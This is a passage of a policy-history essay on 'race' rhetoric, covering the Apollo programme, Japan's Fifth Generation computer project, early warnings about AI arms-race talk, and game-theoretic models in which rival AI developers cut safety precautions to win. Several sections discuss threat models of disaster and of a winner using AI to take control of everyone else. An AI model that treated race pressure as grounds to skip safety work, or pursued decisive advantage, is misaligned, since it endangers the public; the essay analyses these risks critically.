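In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit, and President Kennedy asked for a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". On 25 May he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA had been considering a landing since 1959, but Eisenhower had declined to pay for one. Kennedy agreed to pay because of the contest with the Soviet Union. In a meeting he recorded in November 1962, he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that without that contest the country should not be spending so much, because "I'm not that interested in space".

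The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts Apollo's cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked in 1966 at roughly 4.4%, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*.

NASA's funding began to shrink before anyone reached the Moon. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* records that Congress's funding for the agency peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal year 1965. For fiscal 1968, Congress cut NASA's request by $517 million, while the Vietnam War was pushing up the deficit. NASA's share of the federal budget had fallen to about 2.3% by July 1969, when astronauts first landed, and to about 1% by 1975. NASA made five more landings, the last in 1972, and then told Congress that Apollo needed no more funding. James Webb, who led NASA for most of the 1960s, had feared something like this from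 the start. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* describes how he tried, without much success, to commit the president and Congress to long-term support before the sense of crisis passed.

The race plainly got the United States to the Moon quickly, with the first landing a little over eight years after the first American space flight. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, writes that the country "funded Apollo like a race it had to win" and funded Artemis, its current lunar programme, far more casually. Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by its first landing, while Artemis, counted from 2017, will have cost roughly $105 billion by its own. The comparison is inexact because Artemis reuses older rocket technology and buys its landers from private companies.

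### Kennedy's offer of a joint mission

Kennedy was also willing to stop racing. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025) recounts that within two weeks of his May 1961 speech, he proposed to Khrushchev in Vienna that their countries go to the Moon together. Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first. In February 1962 Kennedy's security adviser urged NASA to "go a little out of their way" to find joint projects, according to a memorandum quoted in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 129*. On 20 September 1963 Kennedy made the offer publicly at the United Nations, where he asked why the two countries should carry out parallel efforts and, as TerraDaily reports, suggested "a joint expedition to the Moon".

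According to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*, the speechwriter Arthur Schlesinger put the offer into a draft on a hunch. He had forgotten about Vienna, and Kennedy's quick approval surprised him. The historian John Logsdon nevertheless connects the offer to Kennedy's search for better relations after the Cuban missile crisis, a search that began with the test-ban treaty of August 1963.

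Congress disliked the idea. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on crewed space flight, told his staff he would as soon cooperate with a Texas rattlesnake. Another House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting Kennedy's $5.7 billion budget request for NASA to $4.2 billion. Congress later barred NASA from spending that year's money on a joint landing without congressional consent. Many legislators had supported Apollo to beat the Soviet Union, so an offer to cooperate put the whole programme at risk.

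A larger obstacle was that the Soviet Union had no programme to land people on the Moon. "The United States was racing only itself," Logsdon said in a talk reported by Seattle Astronomy (2015). In his account, Khrushchev was interested in a partnership until advisers warned him that it would reveal how little the Soviet Union had. That October, Khrushchev said that his country was not planning such flights and wished the Americans success, in a statement reproduced in Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev No Plans to Put Soviet Astronaut on Moon*. The Soviet missile forces also opposed any partnership.

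Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, assessed the offer in early 1964. He thought the Soviets could help by tracking American spacecraft over their territory, and they had 380 hours of human spaceflight experience, compared with about 50 for the Americans. But he expected that combining the two countries' hardware would cost more and delay a landing until well into the 1970s. He judged that cooperation made sense mainly for political reasons.

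A joint landing in the 1960s was therefore very unlikely. A smaller arrangement, such as sharing tracking stations and medical data, was more realistic. Khrushchev's son later wrote that his father was generally receptive to Kennedy's proposal, but Kennedy died two months after the speech, and Khrushchev lost power the following year. In 1975, after the race was over, an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. If Kennedy's offer was a missed opportunity, the loss was mostly diplomatic, since cooperation would probably have delayed the Moon landing.

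The Soviet Union entered the race on 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech to Congress, when its government approved a crewed landing. An engineer who had worked for the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, told the historian Asif Siddiqi that an American test launch in May 1964 might have prompted Korolev to seek approval. If so, American preparations for a race helped create the competitor. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a similar self-fulfilling prophecy in current talk about AI.

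### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in their Apollo spacecraft when a fire broke out and killed them. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, which made ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. NASA's review board never identified the exact source of the fire, but it listed six conditions that led to the disaster: the sealed cabin full of oxygen, the flammable materials inside, vulnerable wiring, vulnerable plumbing, poor means of escape and poor arrangements for rescue.

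Schedule pressure was not on that list, but the board did record signs of haste. The contractor delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders outstanding, and engineers issued 623 more afterwards. The people in charge had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, partly because the rocket held no fuel. In his memoir, the flight director Gene Kranz recalled telling his staff a few days later that they had cared too much about the schedule and that any of them could have called a halt. Kennedy had set his deadline because of the race, and it probably made calling a halt harder.

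The deadline only partly explains the accident. NASA had used pure oxygen on the launch pad successfully in two earlier programmes, which made people complacent. Fires in oxygen-filled test chambers had already injured American servicemen. In March 1961 a similar fire had killed a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, but the Soviet Union kept his death secret until 1986. That secrecy was a harm caused by the rivalry, although the American fires had given NASA enough warning.

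After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, NASA did not fly a crew for more than 20 months. Engineers redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and changed the cabin atmosphere used at launch. The race did not prevent this pause, and NASA still met Kennedy's deadline, but it made the changes only after the three men had died.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The new machines would reason from stored facts and rules, an approach called logic programming. Given the facts that Aiko is Ben's mother and Ben is Chika's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, such a machine could infer that Aiko is Chika's grandmother. *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018) gives the technical goal as "parallel inference",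 which means having many processors follow such chains of reasoning at the same time. Most computers of the time carried out one instruction after another. The planners hoped that the project would produce useful AI, including computers that handled the Japanese language well.

In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), the AI pioneer John McCarthy thought Japan's computer project was an attempt to stop copying foreign science and contribute some of its own. The plan included no commercial products. The book he was reviewing presented the project as much more threatening.

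One of its authors was Edward Feigenbaum, who worked on expert systems, programs that apply rules learned from human specialists. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how Feigenbaum advised the Japanese planners, praised the project in a speech in Tokyo and called for more international collaboration. He then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the danger. In 1983 he and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge would soon matter more than raw materials, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, needed to dominate the knowledge industry and was using the project to try. If America did not respond, they warned, it might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

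DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and the head of its computing office, Robert Kahn, visited Japan. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that they concluded the Japanese were far behind in AI and following the wrong approach. They still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan and recommended giving the agency "a substantially higher" sum than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. The result was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which President Reagan signed into law that December.

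The initiative might have existed without Japan. Kahn believed that recent advances in chips, computer design and AI were ready to be combined, and Reagan was already increasing defence research. The public plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "critical problems in defense". Roland and Shiman name the Japanese project as one of four causes and say it is futile to guess what would have happened if any one had been missing. Battista's reaction suggests that fear of Japan at least made Congress more generous.

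A group of American companies also responded, forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a jointly owned research firm, in January 1983. Congress soon reduced the antitrust penalties that such ventures risked. The race thus led competing American firms to work together, contrary to what critics of race talk usually expect.

A British delegation came back from Tokyo alarmed, and in 1982 a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom recommended a national programme. The Alvey programme revived British AI, which had been short of money since a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill dismissed much of the field. The European Community set up a larger scheme, ESPRIT. Garvey says the American budget inspired it, though European officials and electronics companies had been planning a joint programme for some time.

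The Japanese figure in the table is from Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). The figures for MCC and Strategic Computing are from Roland and Shiman, and the last two are from Garvey.

| Programme | Money |
|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | $417 million over about ten years |
| MCC (American companies) | Nearly $70 million a year by 1985 |
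| Strategic Computing (United States) | $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey (Britain) | $500 million |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | $1.5 billion over five years |

The Western programmes cost far more than the Japanese project they were meant to answer. Garvey (2020) says in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* that Japan's announcement started a global race that lasted more than a decade. The race was lopsided because Japan was not building weapons, while the American programme included a driverless vehicle for the Army and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots.

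Japan did not come to dominate computing. A New York Times article reproduced by San José State University reported that the project missed many of its goals but trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. Philip Treleaven judged the project more favorably in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. He thought its most valuable part was the plan, which had brought the country's experts together.

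Strategic Computing never produced the promised thinking machines. DARPA cancelled the Army vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The programme's speech recognition research met or exceeded expectations, and the programme helped make computers with many processors practical. Some people in the programme claimed that one system for planning the loading of military supplies saved enough during the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the initiative had spent on AI. Under Alvey, British companies and universities learned to work together, but the programme did little to make the British computer industry more competitive.

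Much of the enthusiasm rested on expert systems, which failed easily outside a narrow subject. By the end of the 1980s, customers were disappointed and investment in AI had collapsed. Garvey blames the exaggerated promises and threats that had attracted the money. Race talk can slow progress this way without restricting anyone, because funders who have paid for a false emergency may be slow to pay again. But AI had already gone through a similar collapse in the early 1970s, after researchers made exaggerated promises that had nothing to do with competition from Japan.

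### Which research, and on what terms

Larger budgets do not show that governments spent the money well. When Webb asked for an extra $2 billion in 1963, nearly 80% of the increase was for human space flight. NASA's science budget was also to rise by half, as Apollo Explorer notes, but the contest with the Soviet Union had put human space flight first. A government choosing purely for scientific value would probably have sent more instruments and fewer people.

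The American figures for AI show the same pattern. Between 1984 and 1988, federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million to $274 million. The share for applied research, which is directed at a particular use, rose from 58% to 69%. Spending on basic research still almost doubled, from $44 million to $86 million. Strategic Computing did not cause the whole shift, because the applied share of the rest of the federal AI budget also rose, from 22% to 46%. Congress had been pressing the Defense Department since 1969 to support only research with a clear military use.

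Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist who reviewed the programme for the Pentagon, thought the choice of projects mattered more than the amount spent. He warned of "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. His warning proved right about the driverless vehicle but wrong about speech recognition.

A programme can have more money than ever and still be less safe, less open or less well directed than it might have been. Students who took loans under the 1958 education act had to sign loyalty oaths, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Education in Crisis*, and several universities withdrew from the loan scheme in protest. Feigenbaum dropped his call for collaboration with Japan once he was raising money to compete with it. NASA's astronauts worked to a deadline Kennedy had set for the sake of a contest.

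Sputnik and the Moon race made research larger and faster, so supporters of the missed-opportunity view are unlikely to find support in falling budgets. Better evidence would be that good researchers were shut out, useful partners were turned away, or money went to impressive projects instead of promising ones. The computing programmes of the 1980s provide some evidence of misdirected money. The real-harm view needs evidence about safety, and this history includes one fatal accident in which the race probably played some part. Neither Sputnik nor the Fifth Generation project led a government to close its research to foreigners, so these cases do not show what happens when race talk leads to restrictions instead of grants.

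## The first warnings about AI race talk, 2015 to 2018

AI researchers first used the phrase "arms race" mainly to warn against robot weapons. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a British professor of AI, described "an emerging arms race among the hi-tech nations" to build autonomous submarines and other weapons, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence arms race*. By 2017, people were using the phrase for national AI plans as a whole, and some researchers had begun to warn about the phrase itself.

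### From robot weapons to national plans

On 28 July 2015 two AI professors, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, announced an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people among the first signatories. The total later passed 34,000.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) concerned weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, such as a small armed helicopter that hunts for people who fit a description. It excluded cruise missiles and drones whose targets a person selects. The signatories wrote that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. They argued that these weapons need no rare or costly materials, so every significant power could mass-produce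 them, and that they would soon reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

The letter used "arms race" in its strict sense, a competition in weapons, and aimed to stop one. It also raised a milder worry, that AI weapons might tarnish the field and provoke a public backlash that "curtails its future societal benefits". It therefore contained an early form of both the real-harm view and the missed-opportunity view, though it applied these views to AI weapons rather than to how people talked about them.

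Governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva that April, and Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter should "help move the UN talks along". Progress was slow, and in August 2017, after the UN had postponed a meeting, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed a second letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017). A commentary in Defense One (2018) argued that it was unlikely any major military would limit itself in so strategic a field, partly because rivals could not easily check whether it was keeping its word.

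By then the phrase had a wider meaning. In July 2017 China published its New Generation AI Development Plan. According to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, China aimed to catch up in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become a global leader by 2030. Chinese officials' talk of merging military and civilian technology added to American unease. In September Vladimir Putin called AI the future "not only for Russia, but for all humankind" and said that whoever led in it would rule the world. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits him with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. CSET's *Mainframes* includes headlines about an AI arms race from Wired, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal among its examples.

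Race talk also came from Russia and China. In *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperating, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) set Putin's remark beside a line from the Chinese plan about building "China's first-mover advantage". American politicians who avoided the word "race" would still have had to respond to these statements. But the ambition stated in China's plan does not establish that the country was building AI mainly in response to the United States, as it would in an arms race.

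Some Western writers expected a race and disliked the prospect. In June 2018 Hogarth, in *AI Nationalism*, predicted that governments would protect national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent, and that the resulting arms race might bring AGI (AI that does most mental work at least as well as people) sooner. He made clear that he was not endorsing nationalism, which he called "a dangerous path". That September, *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the think tank CNAS, forecast many AI arms races instead of a single contest between America and China, because AI is software with countless uses. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, later rejected the phrase "arms race".

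### Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the talk, the race and the victory

Four months after China's plan appeared, two Cambridge researchers finished a paper on the dangers of both an AI race and race talk. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, accepted that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", such as companies' competition for a small pool of talented researchers. They then described the possible dangers of talking about a race without running one, of running one, and of somebody winning. The paper shared the best paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society, according to AIES's *Best Paper Award* (2018).

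Talk of an AI race can do damage even if there is no race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, which draws on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how people start to see ethical considerations as "impediments" once they view AI as a fierce competition.

An actual race adds pressure that changing the language might not remove. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh name two main risks: a race to the bottom on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict.

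Winning the race could be dangerous even if the winner had taken every precaution. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 talk asked "What if race is won?" and listed concentration of power as one concern. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the owner could take control of everyone else, for instance by military force. People who say that America must win usually have this danger in mind, but they worry about it only if China wins.

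Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed that people, including AI researchers, describe AI in ways that foster collaboration and responsible progress. This was a reasonable place to start in 2017, when most leading researchers still published their work openly and moved between countries. But the remedy was limited, because researchers have little control over what presidents say about AI. In his 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that competition can drive innovation, and pointed out that "race" covers several contests, over national strategies, staff, business uses and emerging markets.

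People have kept looking for a better description than "arms race". One expert quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* recommends the Space Race as a model, because diplomacy during that rivalry produced a framework of rules. America's 2025 Action Plan also compares AI to the Space Race, but as a race to win. A new comparison may therefore change little unless people agree on what it means.

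Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh analyzed the potential risks of race talk conceptually, but did not measure how often it leads anyone to drop a precaution. An earlier mathematical paper gives a precise account of why competitors who all fear a disaster might still make one likely.

### A model of the race

In October 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Racing to the precipice*, which presents a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for helpful discussions.

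Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner that took 70% of the possible precautions would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

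A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely. A disaster gives every team 0, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, while at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

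They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable both are. The leader is ahead in capability by *D* and chooses a safety level of *s*. To overtake it, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its expected payoff from winning that way is about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

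*s* − *D* ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), that is, as long as *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues therefore give its safety level as *D*/*e*, capped at 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it lets the leader win | Follower's payoff if it overtakes |
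|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match because the leader raises its safety as far as it can without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, a leader that raised its safety from 0.4 to 0.6 would lose the race. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would expect if the leader won.

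Both teams in the model understand the danger, and neither is reckless. The leader always wins, but it takes fewer precautions than it considers adequate because the follower could otherwise overtake it. An agreement could leave both teams better off. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader expects a payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both agreed to take every precaution and did so, the leader would still win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.5. So missing the opportunity to cooperate also causes the 60% chance of disaster.

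At an enmity of 1, the follower would get nothing with or without the agreement, so it would have no reason to sign. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects.

### How words could enter the model

The model has no variable for rhetoric, so rhetoric can affect its results only by changing another variable, most likely enmity. If years of hostile speeches raised enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 while the lead stayed at 0.2, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 60%. This gives the real-harm view a mechanism, but its first step, that rhetoric raises enmity, is untested. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss rhetoric, and their mathematics does not show that speeches make engineers or generals more afraid of a rival's success.

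The size of the effect also depends on how close the race is. With a lead of 0.6, the same rise in enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 would make no difference, because the leader could take every precaution in both cases. The risk would start to rise only when enmity passed 0.6, and would reach 40% at an enmity of 1.

Defenders of race talk can use the model too. The danger depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity, so talk that mobilises money and talent could reduce it by widening the lead by a larger proportion than it raised the enmity. In the earlier example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 gave a 60% chance of disaster. If alarm about China doubled the enmity to 1 but raised America's lead to 0.5, the chance would fall to 50%. If the lead grew only to 0.3, because China had heard the same speeches and invested more too, the chance would rise to 70%. The missile gap and the Moon race suggest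 that rivals often respond, sometimes after a delay of years.

Enmity may also be high whatever politicians say, because people who expect a Chinese victory to bring lasting authoritarian rule would consider it almost as bad as a disaster.

### What happens when rivals know more

Armstrong and colleagues compared what happens when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, when each team knows only its own, and when no team knows even its own. They thought the last case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

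To find the average risk, they assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
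| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In every case compared, the danger is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, because a team that has no idea where it stands gains little on average from cutting corners on safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so a dangerous winner emerges only if both teams are weak. When the teams also know each other's capability, strong teams take large risks too if they are evenly matched. Full information is therefore more dangerous than partial information when skill matters a lot, although it can be safer when skill matters less and enmity is moderate.

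More competitors usually increase the risk. With *μ* and enmity both at 1 and full information, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 67% to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers. They add that secrecy can reduce risk in some of these cases but also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement depends on.

These results apply directly to race talk, which often consists of claims about how close the other side is. A false report that a rival has nearly caught up could have the same effect as a true one.

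### What later models changed

The 2013 model leaves no room for luck, because the team with the higher score always wins. Ten years later Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the weaker side a chance. In their model of two states, the probability that the state with the better score wins is

1 / (1 + *exp*(−*m* × *L*)),

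where *L* is its lead in score, *exp* is the exponential function, and *m* is what they call decisiveness, the degree to which a small lead settles the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and more than 99% when it is 30. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety returns to the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*, exactly as in the earlier model.

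The 80% and 60% in the worked example therefore describe an extreme case. When luck plays a larger part in the race, cutting corners improves a state's odds of winning less, so states do less of it. When *m* is near zero, they take every precaution. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that full information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. With *μ* at 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, that means an *m* above about 6. Below that level, knowing each other's capabilities reduces the danger, because states that discover a large gap in capability compete less.

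This gives race talk a second way to do harm. Race talk often claims that a small lead will decide everything, which implies that *m* is high. If Arbel and Tokson are right that AI has no finish line and that discoveries leak quickly to whoever is behind, *m* is low, and in the model, well-informed states would be fairly careful. Officials persuaded that *m* is high would take unnecessary risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't draw this conclusion about rhetoric, but they explain their historical cases largely in terms of what governments believed.

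Their main example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. Spending rose sharply, and in 1945 the United States carried out the first nuclear test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was improbable but remained worried until the test was over. The timing fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain the secrecy and the hurry.

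A mistaken belief about a rival helped to start that programme. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

The other cases fit the model less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap to show that a state which wrongly believes it is far behind will take dangerous steps. But the danger in that case came from the number of missiles, while their model is about cutting corners while developing a new technology. They contrast the missile gap with South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret and so did not provoke its rivals into a race. The examples make the mechanism easier to picture, but four or five cases chosen to illustrate a model cannot test it.

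Further changes to the assumptions mostly increase the danger. In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's tests go wrong, as they well might in a race with many trials. A state then bears all the delay from its own caution but controls only part of the risk. This can halve the precautions each side takes when neither knows its own capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both sides' tests count equally.

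A wide lead can also be dangerous, although in the worked example a larger *D* always makes the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that decide over time whether to use a technology or wait until they understand it better. A highly hostile state that is somewhat behind may gamble on a risky version because it has no other way to win. If it catches up, the shared risk falls. In the model, making a technology safer can also fail to reduce the overall risk, because states respond by using it more boldly.

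*To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many rounds, which is closer to how companies work, since they release one system after another and can change course in between. Participants that ignore safety procedures move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. A participant that follows the procedures half the time runs half the risk.

All these models assume that precautions slow development, which later evidence on military haste can help check. They also leave out the possibility that the losing side attacks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which participants act as governments and AI companies. In many games, strong safety work failed to prevent disaster because a state that was behind started a conflict to stop its rival from locking in its power. In the 2013 model,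 a leader that takes every precaution has no chance of disaster. The games suggest that such a leader might still face a war, although the players do not face the consequences of a real one.

Players representing China tended to prioritize aligned AI and took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. The companies generally behaved less responsibly than either government. This matters if the race in practice is mainly between American companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh later said.

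## The case that race talk mainly costs progress, 2018 to 2022

Models of an AI race estimate the risk of disaster but leave out how rivalry affects research. From 2018, several specialists in China and military technology wrote about this effect. They thought Americans who spoke of an AI arms race misunderstood how the field worked and might damage it. They made the best arguments for the missed-opportunity view, though most also feared something worse than slow progress.

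The full argument is that officials who believe they are in a race treat AI as a secret to guard, so they restrict foreign researchers, joint projects and publication. Talented people leave or never come, and those who remain have fewer ideas and less data to work with. Money goes to a few impressive systems instead of ordinary uses across the economy. This makes AI arrive later and work less well, but does not cause a catastrophe.

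Helen Toner came close to this position in her 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris, but she was criticising restrictions on research. The "missed opportunity" she mentioned was President Trump's failure to rally other countries to press China on trade and other rules. Neither she nor the other critics of that period made the whole case, so the version here combines points from different people.

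### Why guarding AI could backfire

In 2019 Toner testified to a congressional commission on the risks of America's dealings with China. She wanted its members to stop thinking of AI as a "widget" they could keep inside the country, because researchers published nearly everything they found and companies gave away the software for building AI systems. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" to see whether a sentence still made sense, and a plan to keep advanced statistics from China sounds absurd.

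In Toner's view, restrictions work only if a technology can be contained and its researchers agree that it should be. Missile engineers accept rules that treat letting a foreigner work on controlled technology in an American laboratory as an export, but AI researchers probably would not. Many were outraged when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Toner expected a worse reaction if the government withheld such work. Some researchers would move to Canada, Britain or their home countries, and the rest would no longer benefit from reading one another's work and sharing the same tests.

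The United States had a lot of foreign talent to lose. A chart in Toner's testimony showed that migration had brought the United States a net gain of about 190,000 patent-holding inventors and China a net loss of about 50,000. She guessed that a chart of AI researchers would look similar. Two machine-learning students at Tsinghua University in Beijing had told her that American companies offered by far the best internships.

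Toner also named hacking software as an exception. Governments have kept it secret, she thought, partly because its makers don't expect it to improve hospitals or schools. AI companies were already putting pressure on the openness she wanted to protect, even without a hostile state involved. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the details of the design, citing commercial competition as well as safety.

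Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, applied the argument to cooperation between countries. They were responding to Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate who had said that America might be losing the AI arms race to China. They called that framing "wrong and counterproductive" because it makes Americans less willing to share data and software. They wrote that AI work on climate change, disaster response and pandemics was lagging behind commercial and military AI, and would benefit from joint investment led by the United States and China. They did not measure the lag, and the framing can explain only part of it, because companies would have little reason to pay for disaster response even without a race.

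A fair estimate of the progress lost to restrictions on collaboration would leave out projects that should never have gone ahead. Elsa Kania, a CSET researcher who studied the Chinese military, said on the Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative* that barring American companies and universities from all AI work in China would damage American innovation. But she wanted limits on work with institutions such as China's National University of Defense Technology, and she objected to joint papers on target recognition. Toner pointed out on the same programme that basic research on computer vision can serve both harmless products and the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

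### Impressive inventions and ordinary uses

Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher who translates Chinese writing on AI, doubted that governments in a race would back the right technology. He explained why in an interview and talk, *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream* (Wiblin and Harris 2020). In the late nineteenth century the United States and Germany overtook Britain in industrial power. Ding credits machine tools more than the new industries historians often cite, such as electricity and chemicals, which he thinks probably did little for productivity until after 1914. The tools cut metal precisely enough to make parts interchangeable, and American factories used them to make guns, sewing machines and bicycles.

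His modern equivalent was the "industrial internet", in which factory machines exchange data and predict when they will need repairs. Few politicians would call that a Sputnik moment. Ding complained that people who did use the phrase never made clear what the two countries were racing for. The goal might be a particular weapon, better military logistics or a more productive economy, and each would require different spending.

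Ding had contributed to the confusion himself with a 2018 report on China's AI plans, which included an index that put Chinese capabilities at about half of America's. By late 2019 he considered a single score a poor guide, because a country can lead in software for its own language while trailing in the tools that everyone builds on.

Each country also thought it was behind the other. After the Obama administration published three papers on AI in 2016, Chinese strategists worried that China had fallen behind, and the Chinese government issued its own plan in 2017. Americans then worried that China had a plan and the United States did not, which Toner called "a little bit farcical". Ding noted that interest groups gain from such worries, because an agency that claims to be losing can ask for more money.

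In Rationally Speaking's *Misconceptions about China and artificial intelligence* (2019), Toner described how weak arguments of this kind survive. Officials have so little time for each subject that a simple version of an idea sticks. One example was the belief that China would win because its larger population and weaker privacy rules gave it more data. But shopping records don't help an army read satellite images, and America had far more of that kind of military data.

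Ding's argument is convincing about what makes countries rich, but less convincing about the effects of race talk. Expensive, prestigious research sometimes produces tools that everyone uses. For example, companies spent heavily on large language models to outdo one another, and those models soon became everyday products.

### What the same critics feared besides lost progress

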